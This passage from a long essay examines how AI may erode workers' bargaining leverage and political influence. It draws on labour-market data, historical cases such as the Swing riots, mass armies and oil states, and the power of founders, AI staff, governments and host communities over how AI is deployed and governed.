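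Looking at white-collar workers of all ages, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimate that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had stayed on its 2005–2019 path (reported in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The number of these jobs has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million. Again, employers mostly avoided hiring rather than laying people off.

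The estimated number of missing jobs depends heavily on the trend chosen. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon, an economist at the same institute, extended the 2015–2019 growth trend for a group of office-based industries and got a figure twice as large. Neither estimate separates the effect of AI from the effects of higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The number of missing jobs doesn't directly measure leverage, but people with fewer openings to apply for have less to fall back on when they negotiate.

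A model by Bryan Seegmiller and three other economists predicts that AI will reduce demand for office jobs relative to manual ones over the next 5 to 10 years, with the largest fall in jobs that require an average level of education. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?* (2026) explains that they compared patents from 1850 to 2024 with descriptions of job tasks, and counted a task as exposed if a patent closely matched it. New technology mostly replaced manual tasks until the middle of the 20th century, after which it increasingly replaced mental ones too.

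The forecast assumes that AI will affect jobs in the way earlier technologies did. It also covers only shares of the workforce, so manual workers' share could grow even if they gained no jobs. More jobs wouldn't necessarily bring more leverage either, since the inventory clerks' pay fell while their number nearly tripled.

### Who keeps leverage inside an office

Within the same occupation, AI seems to weaken the leverage of junior workers before that of senior workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at replacing book knowledge than knowledge gained through practice. Occupations that depend more on practice had faster job growth among mid-career and senior workers. Experience gave less protection in occupations with few graduates, where workers exposed to AI fell behind up to the age of 30.

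Hiring fewer juniors could give today's seniors more bargaining power for a while, because a firm that trains nobody will have fewer experienced people to choose from in ten years. A shortage of young recruits similarly raised the pay of teamsters who drove horse-drawn wagons. The seniors who benefit will be those with judgment that AI still lacks. If a senior accountant spends most of the day checking juniors' work, and AI produces work that needs little checking, the firm needs fewer senior accountants too.

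Having the final say over work doesn't guarantee leverage. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, imagine an AI system that does the monthly accounts at 80% of a bookkeeper's quality, with one person catching the errors of fifty such systems. Like the engineers who only sign designs, that reviewer would compete with former colleagues for the job.

Client relationships can give more lasting leverage because clients may follow an employee who leaves. Suppose a financial adviser brings in $300,000 a year, and clients who account for half of that revenue would follow the adviser to a rival firm. The employer would lose $150,000 a year however good its AI was, and the rival would pay to gain that revenue. The relationship therefore improves the adviser's outside option and worsens the employer's. An analyst who writes reports for the same clients lacks this leverage,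 even if the reports are excellent.

This leverage weakens if a contract bars the adviser from taking clients elsewhere, or if clients get used to asking an AI directly. Seegmiller's team found that technology had displaced very few interpersonal tasks in the past, which is mildly encouraging for people in such roles. Scores for jobs' exposure to AI agents are weaker evidence. Gupta and Kumar, for instance, lower a task's score by 25% if it needs personal rapport, 30% if it carries legal accountability and 40% if it requires physical presence. They chose those percentages themselves, so a low score for a job reflects their assumption that these features protect it.

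### The ripple effect

Workers can lose leverage even if no machine can do their work. When AI displaces people from one occupation, some of them look for jobs in another, and employers there have more applicants to choose from. Economists call this a ripple effect. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) points out that exposure scores for single occupations miss this effect, because a job can be affected through its links to heavily exposed jobs.

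The time it takes to learn a trade slows the loss of manual workers' leverage as former office workers move in. Suppose 1,000 people work in a manual trade for $40 an hour, and customers spend a fixed total of $40,000 an hour on their work, so pay falls as more people join. Nobody retires. At the start of each year, 100 former office workers begin training. They could earn $20 an hour elsewhere and think training is worthwhile only while the trade currently pays more than $25.

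| End of year | Hourly pay if training takes one year | Hourly pay if training takes four years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $36.36 | $40.00 |
| 3 | $30.77 | $40.00 |
| 6 | $25.00 | $30.77 |
| 9 | $25.00 | $25.00 |
| 12 | $25.00 | $21.05 |

The longer training delays the fall in pay by three years but makes it deeper, because 300 people are still in training when pay reaches $25, and most of them will join the trade before anyone can adjust. All of the original 1,000 workers still have jobs, and people still do every task, but an employer who once struggled to replace any of these workers can now find someone cheaper.

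Growing demand can cancel the effect. If customers' hourly spending rose by $4,000 each year, the trade with one-year training could absorb 100 newcomers a year and pay would stay at $40. Demand could also shrink, since office workers who lose income may put off having a bathroom fitted.

Changing occupations is hard in practice. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report by the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that about 11 million Americans in declining occupations may need to change jobs within a decade. Only about one in seven of them could move into a growing occupation with little or no retraining, and roughly 85% of growing jobs require a credential or certificate. These are projections, but they suggest that displaced workers will first crowd into jobs they can learn in a few weeks, such as driving or warehouse work. Robots are also closest to doing those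 jobs, so the manual workers with the least training could face competition from displaced workers and from robots at the same time.

Few graduates have moved into manual work so far. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026), 4.3% of American graduates aged 22 to 27 work in farming, construction, installation and production, compared with 21.5% of non-graduates of the same age. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search website, expects most graduates to keep looking for office work, which would leave too many applicants for office jobs and too few for other jobs.

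Office workers may not be able to wait indefinitely for a suitable job. Unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, according to SIEPR, a research institute at Stanford University. HR Dive describes one Hiring Lab scenario in which AI replaces enough tasks to push unemployment in the information sector to 21.2% by 2032.

Office automation may lower electricians' pay by sending people into the trade who have never worked in an office. A 45-year-old accountant who retrains as an electrician gives up years of salary, while a school-leaver who picks an apprenticeship over a business degree gives up much less. Counts of displaced workers would not include the school-leaver, but the effect on electricians' pay would be the same.

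AI could also make skilled trades easier to enter. If a headset could guide a beginner through most electrical repairs, the work would require less expertise and training could be much shorter. Rules requiring a set number of training hours would then protect electricians more than the difficulty of the work would.

### Electricians and the data-centre boom

Electricians who build data centres are a useful test because AI creates the demand for their work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put electricians' median pay at $62,350 in May 2024, compared with $49,500 for all occupations. In November 2025, the head of the construction hiring platform Skillit told *The Wall Street Journal* that workers who moved to data-centre projects often earned 25% to 30% more than before. Some of the increase may pay for long hours or remote sites, and Skillit has a reason to advertise high wages.

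These figures show no sign of a ripple effect, but it is too early to expect one, because someone who began a four-year apprenticeship when ChatGPT came out would not qualify until November 2026.

AI is only one reason these workers are scarce. In slides from March, Levanon (2026) lists a shortage of blue-collar labour alongside a working-age population that has stopped growing and a 2025 change in immigration policy. Admitting more construction workers from abroad could reduce electricians' leverage faster than retraining office staff would.

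Electricians on these sites can also cause expensive delays by striking. Suppose a data centre will earn $2 million a day once it opens, and 500 electricians on the site earn $400 a day each. A 30-day strike would cost them $6 million in wages and delay $60 million of the owner's income, while the idle chips lose value. The owner has good reason to settle quickly unless other qualified crews are available.

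The leverage electricians get from data centre construction depends on how fast companies are building, not on how much compute they already have. If companies build 20 data centres a year, compute keeps growing but demand for builders stays flat. If they cut back to 10, compute still grows but half of the construction work disappears. Finished data centres would not replace that work, because they need far fewer electricians than building sites do. An investment slump could cost electricians much of their bargaining power even if no robots or former office workers compete for their jobs. Apprentices who join during the boom are most at risk, because they may qualify after it has ended.

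## Whether economic leverage turns into political influence

Electricians who can delay a data centre may win higher pay, but this leverage gives them no say in how the finished data centre is used. Governments have some say in that. The arguments about the intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment both rely on the idea that governments listen to ordinary people because they need them. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, an essay on an online forum, traces citizens' influence to industrialisation, when states came to need huge numbers of them to work, pay taxes and fight. AI could end that need and also make it cheaper to watch the population. *AI's economic peril to democracy* (Bell and Korinek, 2024) adds that the process could reinforce itself, because inequality weakens democracy and a weaker democracy does less about inequality.

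There is much more evidence about how people won political rights than about what happens to those rights when rulers no longer need people, and the argument includes claims about both.

### Why elites gave people the vote

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) offers an explanation of why the rich would give the vote to people who would use it to tax them. In the paper's model, a rich elite governs a poor majority that can occasionally threaten a revolution, for instance during a depression or after a lost war. The elite could try to prevent one by taxing itself and handing out the money, but the poor know that the payments will stop once the threat has passed. The vote is a more believable offer because the majority can then set taxes itself every year.

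Payments alone may be enough if the threat returns often. To a poor person, they are worth the same as a steady yearly income of:

w + T × (1 − β × (1 − q))

Here w is the person's income without help, T is the largest payment the elite can make, and q is the chance that the poor can threaten a revolution in any year. The number β, between 0 and 1, is how much people value next year's income compared with this year's.

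Suppose w and T are both 10, β is 0.9, and a revolution would give each poor person the equivalent of 16 a year. If the poor can threaten a revolution in only 20% of years, the elite's payments are worth 12.8, so the poor would revolt unless they got the vote, which is worth 20. If they can threaten one in 80% of years, the payments are worth 18.2 and the elite can stay in power by paying.

A strong labour movement may therefore win benefits instead of the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this result to explain why 19th-century Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, got a welfare state early but did not become a full democracy until 1919. Britain and France had weaker labour movements and extended the vote sooner. By the same logic, workers who expect to lose their leverage to AI should be wary of a promised income that they could not enforce later.

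The model supports the claim that rulers respond to threats, but it doesn't show that those threats depend on rulers needing workers. In the model, the poor threaten to seize the elite's property, not to stop working. People no employer needed could still make that threat if they could overcome the police and the army. On this theory, AI's effect on surveillance and weapons could matter more for political rights than its effect on jobs.

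Much of the history fits the idea that governments extended the vote to prevent revolution. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's first major electoral reform, said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Riots preceded the reform of 1867, and Germany and Sweden became full democracies amid the unrest at the end of the First World War. Women's suffrage fits less well. Acemoglu and Robinson think British women won the vote mostly because social attitudes changed, since the suffragettes' campaign, although sometimes violent, never seriously threatened a revolution.

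British taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900. But Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues later found that democracy does not reliably reduce inequality, so voters can influence a government without getting a larger share of income.

### The Swing riots and the 1832 Reform Act

English farm labourers in the early 19th century earned up to half their winter income by threshing, or beating grain loose from the husks by hand. A horse-powered threshing machine let one worker do the work of about five. In the Swing riots of 1830, labourers across southern and eastern England smashed the machines, burned barns and demanded money from farmers. The riots were named after "Captain Swing", a made-up name signed on many of the threatening letters sent at the time.

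*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) used newspaper adverts and farm surveys to find which of 9,674 parishes had threshing machines. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with machines and 13.6% of those without. Farmers may have avoided machines where they feared trouble, so the study also compared parishes by soil. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which grew less well on heavy clay. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines and fewer riots in 1830–32, although they had been no calmer before 1830. This is good evidence that the machines helped cause the riots.

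The link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, probably because labourers there could find other work. Labourers with few other options, who were more likely to riot, had lost much of their power to bargain by withholding labour, but they could still destroy property. Rioting did them little immediate good, because the army put down the riots and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

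The riots may have had more effect on Parliament. The election of 1831 was effectively a referendum on Grey's reform bill. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the threat of revolution*, counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies and measured how much support for pro-reform candidates had grown since earlier elections. On their simplest estimate, the riots explain about half of the national swing to reform. When they used travel time from Sevenoaks, where the riots began, to separate the effect of the riots from other local differences, the estimated effect was large enough to explain the whole swing.

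The labourers who rioted did not get the vote, even if their riots helped to pass the Great Reform Act of 1832. The Act raised the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, and most of the new voters were fairly prosperous householders and tenant farmers. Unrest among workers displaced by AI could similarly win concessions for people whom the government finds less alarming than the workers themselves.

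Researchers dispute how much the riots mattered. Saiegh (2024) re-examined the election data in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization* and found that the larger estimates come from ignoring how the riots' effect varied between places. He concludes that the evidence does not show that the riots were instrumental in passing reform or that voters backed it out of fear.

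Aidt and Franck found a smaller role for violence when they studied members of Parliament rather than voters. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019) examines the Commons vote of March 1831, which the reformers won by 302 to 301. Petitions and peaceful meetings swayed members more than violence in towns did, and rural riots had no effect. Some members also voted for reform because their own areas would gain seats.

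Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that threats of revolution also led to reform elsewhere in Europe and in Africa. Fear of revolt probably helped spread the vote. But in 1831 peaceful organisation seems to have mattered at least as much, and people can sign a petition whether or not anyone needs their work.

### Mass armies and taxes on the rich

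Military service provides stronger evidence that people get better terms when a state needs them. For most of history, governments could not use millions of soldiers even if they could recruit them, because an army had to live off the land it crossed. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) studies thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Armies grew sharply after 1859, when France first made major use of railways to supply a war. States could then put 10% or more of their population in uniform. Armies shrank after about 1970, as missiles and other precision weapons made large numbers of soldiers less useful. The evidence on missiles is weaker, since countries that already wanted smaller armies may have been more likely to buy missiles.

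Mass armies shifted more of the tax burden onto the rich, because a government that drafts poor men to risk their lives has difficulty justifying low taxes on rich men. Scheve and Stasavage (2012) tested this in *Democracy, War, and Wealth* by comparing inheritance taxes between 1816 and 2000, before and after countries extended the vote or mobilised for a mass war. They found little evidence that extending the vote raised these taxes and very strong evidence that mass mobilisation did.

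Income taxes followed the same pattern. According to New Rambler Review's *Taxation as Compensation*, which discusses a later book by Scheve and Stasavage, the average top rate rose from 4% in 1913 to 63% in 1920 in the advanced economies that mobilised for the First World War, and from 10% to 17% in those that did not. The difference was smaller in the Second World War, partly because countries that stayed out also raised their taxes.

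In *War, inequality, and taxation*, Dorr and Shin (2020) compared up to 18 countries and found that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it. This is worrying for a future in which the owners of compute are extremely rich.

Governments' need for soldiers has since declined, which gives a partial test of what happens when a source of leverage disappears. The United States ended the draft in 1973 and cut its top income tax rate from 70% in 1980 to 28% in 1988. Many things contributed to that cut, including new economic ideas and the growing ease of moving money abroad. But Americans who no longer had to serve kept the vote, as did citizens of Britain and France when those countries ended conscription. Voting rights seem more likely than high taxes on the rich to survive a decline in the need for soldiers. But those governments still needed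 their citizens as workers and taxpayers.

### States that live on oil

A government with enough oil money needs few taxpayers, so oil states are the closest existing test of what might happen if most revenue came from AI. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, and not only in the Middle East. Ross suggests that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low, buy support and pay for strong security forces.

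In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo object that a badly governed country may depend on oil because it has developed little else to sell, so comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark can't show what oil did to Saudi Arabia. They followed individual countries over long periods, starting before many of them had a large oil industry. Countries did not generally become less democratic as they came to rely more on natural resources, and some results suggested that they became more democratic.

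Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that looking at the long history as a whole obscures a change in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Once governments took over the industry, the money went to rulers, and oil-rich dictatorships became less likely than other dictatorships to become democracies.

This evidence explains why dictatorships survive better than it explains why democracies fail. Norway was a stable democracy long before it found oil, and it stayed one. Venezuela also had competitive elections and a great deal of oil, but its democracy failed. A democracy that begins to receive large AI revenues would start from a much better position than most oil states did.

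AI could be worse than oil in another respect, because oil states still need people to run the wells and guard the government. When Iranian oil workers went on strike in late 1978, they cut off much of the Shah's revenue and helped bring down his government within months. If AI could run the industry and robots could guard the government, nobody could do the same.

### Farmers and pensioners

Farmers are one of two groups in rich countries that have a great deal of influence even though the economy needs little or none of their labour. About 41% of American workers were in farming in 1900, compared with less than 2% today. Farming employs around 4% of workers in the European Union, yet farm policy takes up almost a third of the EU's 2021–27 budget. In early 2024, after farmers had blocked roads with tractors in several countries, the European Commission withdrew a plan to halve pesticide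 use. The protests were only part of the reason, because the European Parliament had already rejected the plan.

Farmers' votes often count for more because of where they live. Wyoming and California each elect two US senators, although California has more than 60 times as many people. Farmers are also easier to organise than the taxpayers who fund their subsidies. A $20 billion subsidy shared by 2 million farms is worth $10,000 to each, but it costs each of 340 million Americans only about $59. Farmers therefore have a good reason to join a lobby group, while taxpayers lose too little to make joining one worthwhile.

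Property matters even more for the comparison with AI, because machines replaced mainly farm labourers, while farmers who owned land could buy the machines and produce more. The labourers who rioted in 1830 left no lobby comparable to the farmers'. Farmers therefore show that people who own what is being automated can keep their influence, but they are a poor example of workers doing so.

Pensioners are a better counterexample, because most neither work nor own a business. In the 2020 US election, 76% of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with 51% of those aged 18 to 24. British governments have promised since 2011 to raise the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, wage growth and 2.5%, and have suspended the promise only once.

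Pensions helped to create this influence. The political scientist Andrea Campbell argues in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that Social Security, the US state pension, gave older Americans the money and free time to take part in politics, and a benefit to defend. Poorer pensioners, who depend most on Social Security, were especially likely to take political action over it. A guaranteed income for people who lose their jobs to AI might similarly create a group that defends it.

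Pensioners also have allies among workers, most of whom have older relatives and expect to draw a pension themselves, so they also lose when a government cuts pensions. Voters would be less likely to identify with displaced translators or call-centre staff unless they expected to lose their own jobs too.

Pensioners' votes protect them less when a government depends more heavily on someone else. After 2010, Greek governments cut pensions repeatedly because they depended on emergency loans from other European countries and the International Monetary Fund. A government that depended on a few AI companies for most of its revenue could face similar pressure.

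Farmers and pensioners show that a group can have political influence without doing necessary work. But they live in countries where most other voters do necessary work, and those voters help keep elections meaningful for everyone. No country has yet tested whether democracy can last when the economy needs hardly anyone's labour. The table lists what different groups could still withhold in that case.

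| Group | What it could still withhold | What the threat would depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Former employees | Votes; they could also block roads and sites | Fair elections, and police who tolerate protest |
| Soldiers and police | Obedience | A state that still needs people to use force |
| Farmers who own land | Land and the food grown on it | Secure property rights and a lack of cheap imports |
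| Pensioners | Votes | Fair elections, and a government free to act on the result |
| Owners of compute | Computing power | Few rival suppliers, and a state that will not seize it |

### What could replace labour's leverage

Voting rights would be the most important replacement, because almost every group in the table relies on them. Acemoglu and Robinson's model of the franchise assumes that an elite can't take the vote back, but they recognise that elites have done so. France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, took it away from 2.8 million of them in 1850 and had a coup in 1851.

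In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson argue that democracy gives the rich a motive for a coup because it taxes them more heavily, and that this motive is stronger in more unequal societies. If AI increases inequality, it could give elites more reason to weaken democracy. It could also reduce the number of people whose cooperation they would need to do so.

Voting rights can also be self-reinforcing. Aidt and Leon-Ablan find in *Can Democratic Reforms Promote Political Activism?* that places that gained representation in 1832 petitioned Parliament more afterwards, while places that lost it petitioned less. People who have had the vote for generations can defend it through parties, courts and habits of protest. Officials and soldiers can also refuse unlawful orders, which is a reason to keep people in those jobs even after machines could do them.

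Broad ownership of capital would give people an income that doesn't depend on work, but their leverage would depend on who controls the assets. Alaska pays every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor cut the payment to about half the amount set by the usual formula, and the state's supreme court upheld the decision. Residents could complain and vote but could not withdraw their share of the fund. Shares in people's own names would be harder to take away, though a person with a few shares in an AI company has almost no influence over how it uses its computers.

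In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest that, besides taxing AI services, a state could give each citizen a unique key to a portion of compute. Only that citizen could activate the portion or lease it to others. They compare the resulting leverage to workers' ability to withhold their labour.

The keys could even give citizens more lasting leverage than their labour does. In the earlier example based on Restrepo's model, a strike by half the workforce reduced output by 25% at first, but by only 0.5% once compute had grown about a hundredfold. Suppose citizens in that example instead controlled 40% of the country's compute, and a quarter of them refused to activate their portions. This would stop a tenth of all compute, reducing output by 5% at first and by almost 10% after the same growth in compute.

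That works only if the keys cover a fixed share of all compute, including new data centres. If they covered a fixed number of chips and the total doubled every year, the citizens' 40% would shrink to 5% in three years. Companies could also shrink the citizens' share by building data centres in countries without such a scheme.

As with a strike, one person's refusal would make no difference, so citizens would need something like a union. Poorer people might have to lease out their keys to pay their bills, and would then have nothing to withhold until the lease ended. Short leases would preserve more leverage, but companies would probably pay less for them. If a few firms leased most of the keys on long contracts, citizens would have an income but little control.

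Hendrycks and colleagues sketch the idea but do not explain how to enforce it. Somebody would have to design chips that run only with the right key, and whoever could override that design would hold the real power. A government could promise never to use an override, but that promise would have the same weakness as the elite's offer of payments in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. Citizens would be safer if several independent bodies had to agree before anyone could bypass the keys. They are more likely to win this safeguard while employers and governments still need their work.

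## Who can influence how AI is deployed and governed

Several groups can already withhold something that AI companies need, although no country has given its citizens keys to compute. These groups can use their leverage to influence deployment and governance. Deployment is where and how people use AI, such as whether a hospital lets it read scans. Governance is the rules on building and using AI, such as a law requiring companies to test a model before they release it. Leverage over one doesn't guarantee leverage over the other. The dockworkers' contract limits machines in American ports until 2030, but it gives the union no say in how companies train AI models.

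The table summarises each group's position. The entries on what groups want are simplifications, because their members often disagree.

| Group | What it can withhold | What it has won | What it wants | What would end its leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | Approval of company decisions | Voting control at some companies | Growth under their own direction | Departures, or a government takeover |
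| Investors | New money | A share of profits, but often few votes | Returns | A company that can pay for its own growth |
| AI staff | Scarce skills and inside knowledge | The end of a military contract, and a chief executive's return | High pay and, for some, limits on AI's use | AI that can do research without them |
| Governments | Contracts, chip exports and legal permission | Voluntary safety commitments | National strength, growth and safety | Dependence on a few AI companies |
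| Host communities | Permits, power and water | Redesigned projects and new electricity charges | Affordable power and enough water | Other places willing to host |
| Voters and displaced workers | Votes | Little so far | Secure work and, for many, slower change | Unfair elections, or parties that offer no choice |

### Founders and investors

Founders can control a company without owning much of it. Anthropic arranged this before it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of share:

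| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% on most matters | Yes |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a single share | 50.1% on most matters | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake | Elects a majority of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | None |
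| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Based on the article's other share numbers, the seven founders together own roughly 10% of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave the group with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the votes.

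Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, has similar control on his own. He has about 61% of the votes with roughly 13% of the shares, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. Unlike Anthropic's founders, he would lose votes if he gave those shares away. But if most of Anthropic's founders can't agree on how to vote, their special share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

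Anthropic set up the trust to protect its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Trustees choose most of the directors but have no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They therefore influence governance only indirectly and deployment hardly at all. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If that is right, the employees' limited votes could matter a great deal in a dispute between the founders and the trust.

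Investors' leverage comes from their money, not their votes, and they have it mainly before they invest. They could have refused to buy shares that came with so little control, but they paid a record $81.3 billion for them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). With the $131 billion Anthropic already had, that would cover little more than a quarter of its commitments to buy compute, which Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases, which may be a narrower measure, and the money would cover about half of that. On either figure, Anthropic has to earn much more or go back to investors, who could then demand more control.

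These commitments also show that the owners of AI companies and the owners of compute are often different people. Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic, but they rent it chips and data centres. They can't simply cut it off while a contract lasts, but they can refuse new capacity or charge more for it. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) notes that customers may seem to have a choice of AI models when all the models depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier. If compute stays scarce, those suppliers could have more lasting leverage than founders with secure votes.

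Competition also limits founders' power. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it develops AI that can improve AI, and would slow down only if the whole industry did. Founders with 50.1% of the votes can order their own company to stop, but not its rivals.

### AI staff

AI researchers and engineers can quit, and few people could replace them. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) attributes their past success in campaigns to this scarcity and to a shared culture.

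In 2018, Google was helping the US Department of Defense analyse drone footage with AI under Project Maven. About 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest and around a dozen resigned. The signatories were only about 5% of the workforce, but Google needed to recruit from a small pool of AI specialists, many of whom disliked military work. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons.

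OpenAI's staff won a much faster victory in November 2023. The board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. In terms of the bargaining formula, the staff had an excellent outside option, while the board's alternative to a deal was a company with almost no staff. Altman returned within five days and most of the board left. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but that right gave it little power once the staff threatened to leave. Anthropic's trustees could face the same problem if they used their power against the wishes of the staff.

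Staff at AI companies have resisted military work less in recent years, according to Reis. Workers at Google and Amazon campaigned against a cloud-computing contract with Israel, but the companies kept it, and Google fired about 50 people after protests in 2024. This may be because most large AI companies now work with the military, so an employee who quits on principle has fewer other employers to choose from.

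Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed it would be safe to release their companies' strongest internal models. Some thought the companies could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

These employees have the same scarce skills as OpenAI's staff had in 2023, but they would find it harder to use them as leverage. In 2023 almost all of the staff wanted the same thing, and Microsoft was ready to hire them. Employees who want training to stop have no obvious rival to join, because the rivals are also training models. They may also lose money. Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina,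 2026). That money makes it easier to quit, but a halt to training would probably reduce the value of their remaining shares.

### When AI does the research

AI could eventually take away the staff's leverage by doing their research. METR, which evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out how much AI was already speeding up research there. METR examined internal data on models, computing and employment, and interviewed about fifteen people.

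METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 times or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from other companies.

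METR tentatively judges that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI's help would explain about 40% of the current pace. Anthropic might not be able to keep up 40% of the pace without its researchers, though, because AI may only be making them faster.

The difference matters in a hypothetical lab that made one unit of progress per year before AI began to help. Half of its researchers now stop work for a year.

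| What AI does | Progress with all researchers | Progress with half of them | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 (50%) |
| Doubles what each researcher achieves | 2 | 1 | 1 (50%) |
| Achieves 3 units alone, while researchers add 1 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 (12.5%) |

If AI doubles each researcher's output, a lab loses twice as much progress in a walkout, so the researchers gain leverage. They lose it if AI does most of the research alone, because a walkout would then barely slow the lab. METR's estimate of the overall pace doesn't show which case applies, and AI staff may have more leverage in 2026 than they did in 2023. But METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, so this could change quickly. The last researchers to lose their leverage would probably be those who decide which experiments to run with the lab's limited compute.

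Staff also know things that outsiders don't. Anthropic gave the evaluator METR unusual access and did not pay it for the assessment, but kept the right to remove confidential information. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Employees can check both judgements against evidence that readers can't see, so if AI replaced most of them, fewer people would know enough to warn anyone.

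### Governments

Only governments can lawfully ban things and use force, but they often bargain with AI companies. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, which gives it leverage over Chinese developers until they can smuggle in enough chips or make their own. It can use contracts and security powers to influence American companies.

In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A federal court in California ruled on 27 August that the designation was unlawful retaliation (Allmind, *Anthropic IPO Preview*, 2026). Anthropic was able to refuse because it had many other customers and could go to court. A company that earned most of its money from the military would have found it much harder to set such limits.

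The government has also won voluntary safety commitments from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, the six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. Because the commitments are voluntary, their strength depends on whether the government is willing to withhold something from a company that breaks them.

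That willingness may be limited. Reis argues that states often have more reason to rely on powerful companies than to restrain them, because the companies add to national strength. A government that wants to stay ahead of China has a reason not to slow its own developers. As the military and civil service come to depend on a few AI systems, canceling contracts would also hurt the government.

AI companies can also put pressure on politicians. *Last Place in the AI-First Economy*, which Mateescu, Nguyen and Pinto wrote for the advocacy-minded institute Data & Society, reports that industry-funded super PACs are working to defeat legislators who favour stricter AI rules. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on American elections. The paper also reports that the federal government has tried to stop states from making such rules and has used tariffs to press other countries to regulate technology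 companies less. A smaller country may therefore have little say over AI that its citizens use every day.

### Communities that host data centres

Data centres need land, power and water, so local authorities can sometimes stop or change them. How much a town can demand depends on the company's next best site. Suppose a data centre would be worth $100 million to a company in one town and $90 million in another. If the first town demands more than $10 million in taxes or other benefits, the company is better off building in the second. If the same national rules bound both towns, the company could not use one town to bargain down the other, and together they could demand up to $90 million wherever it built.

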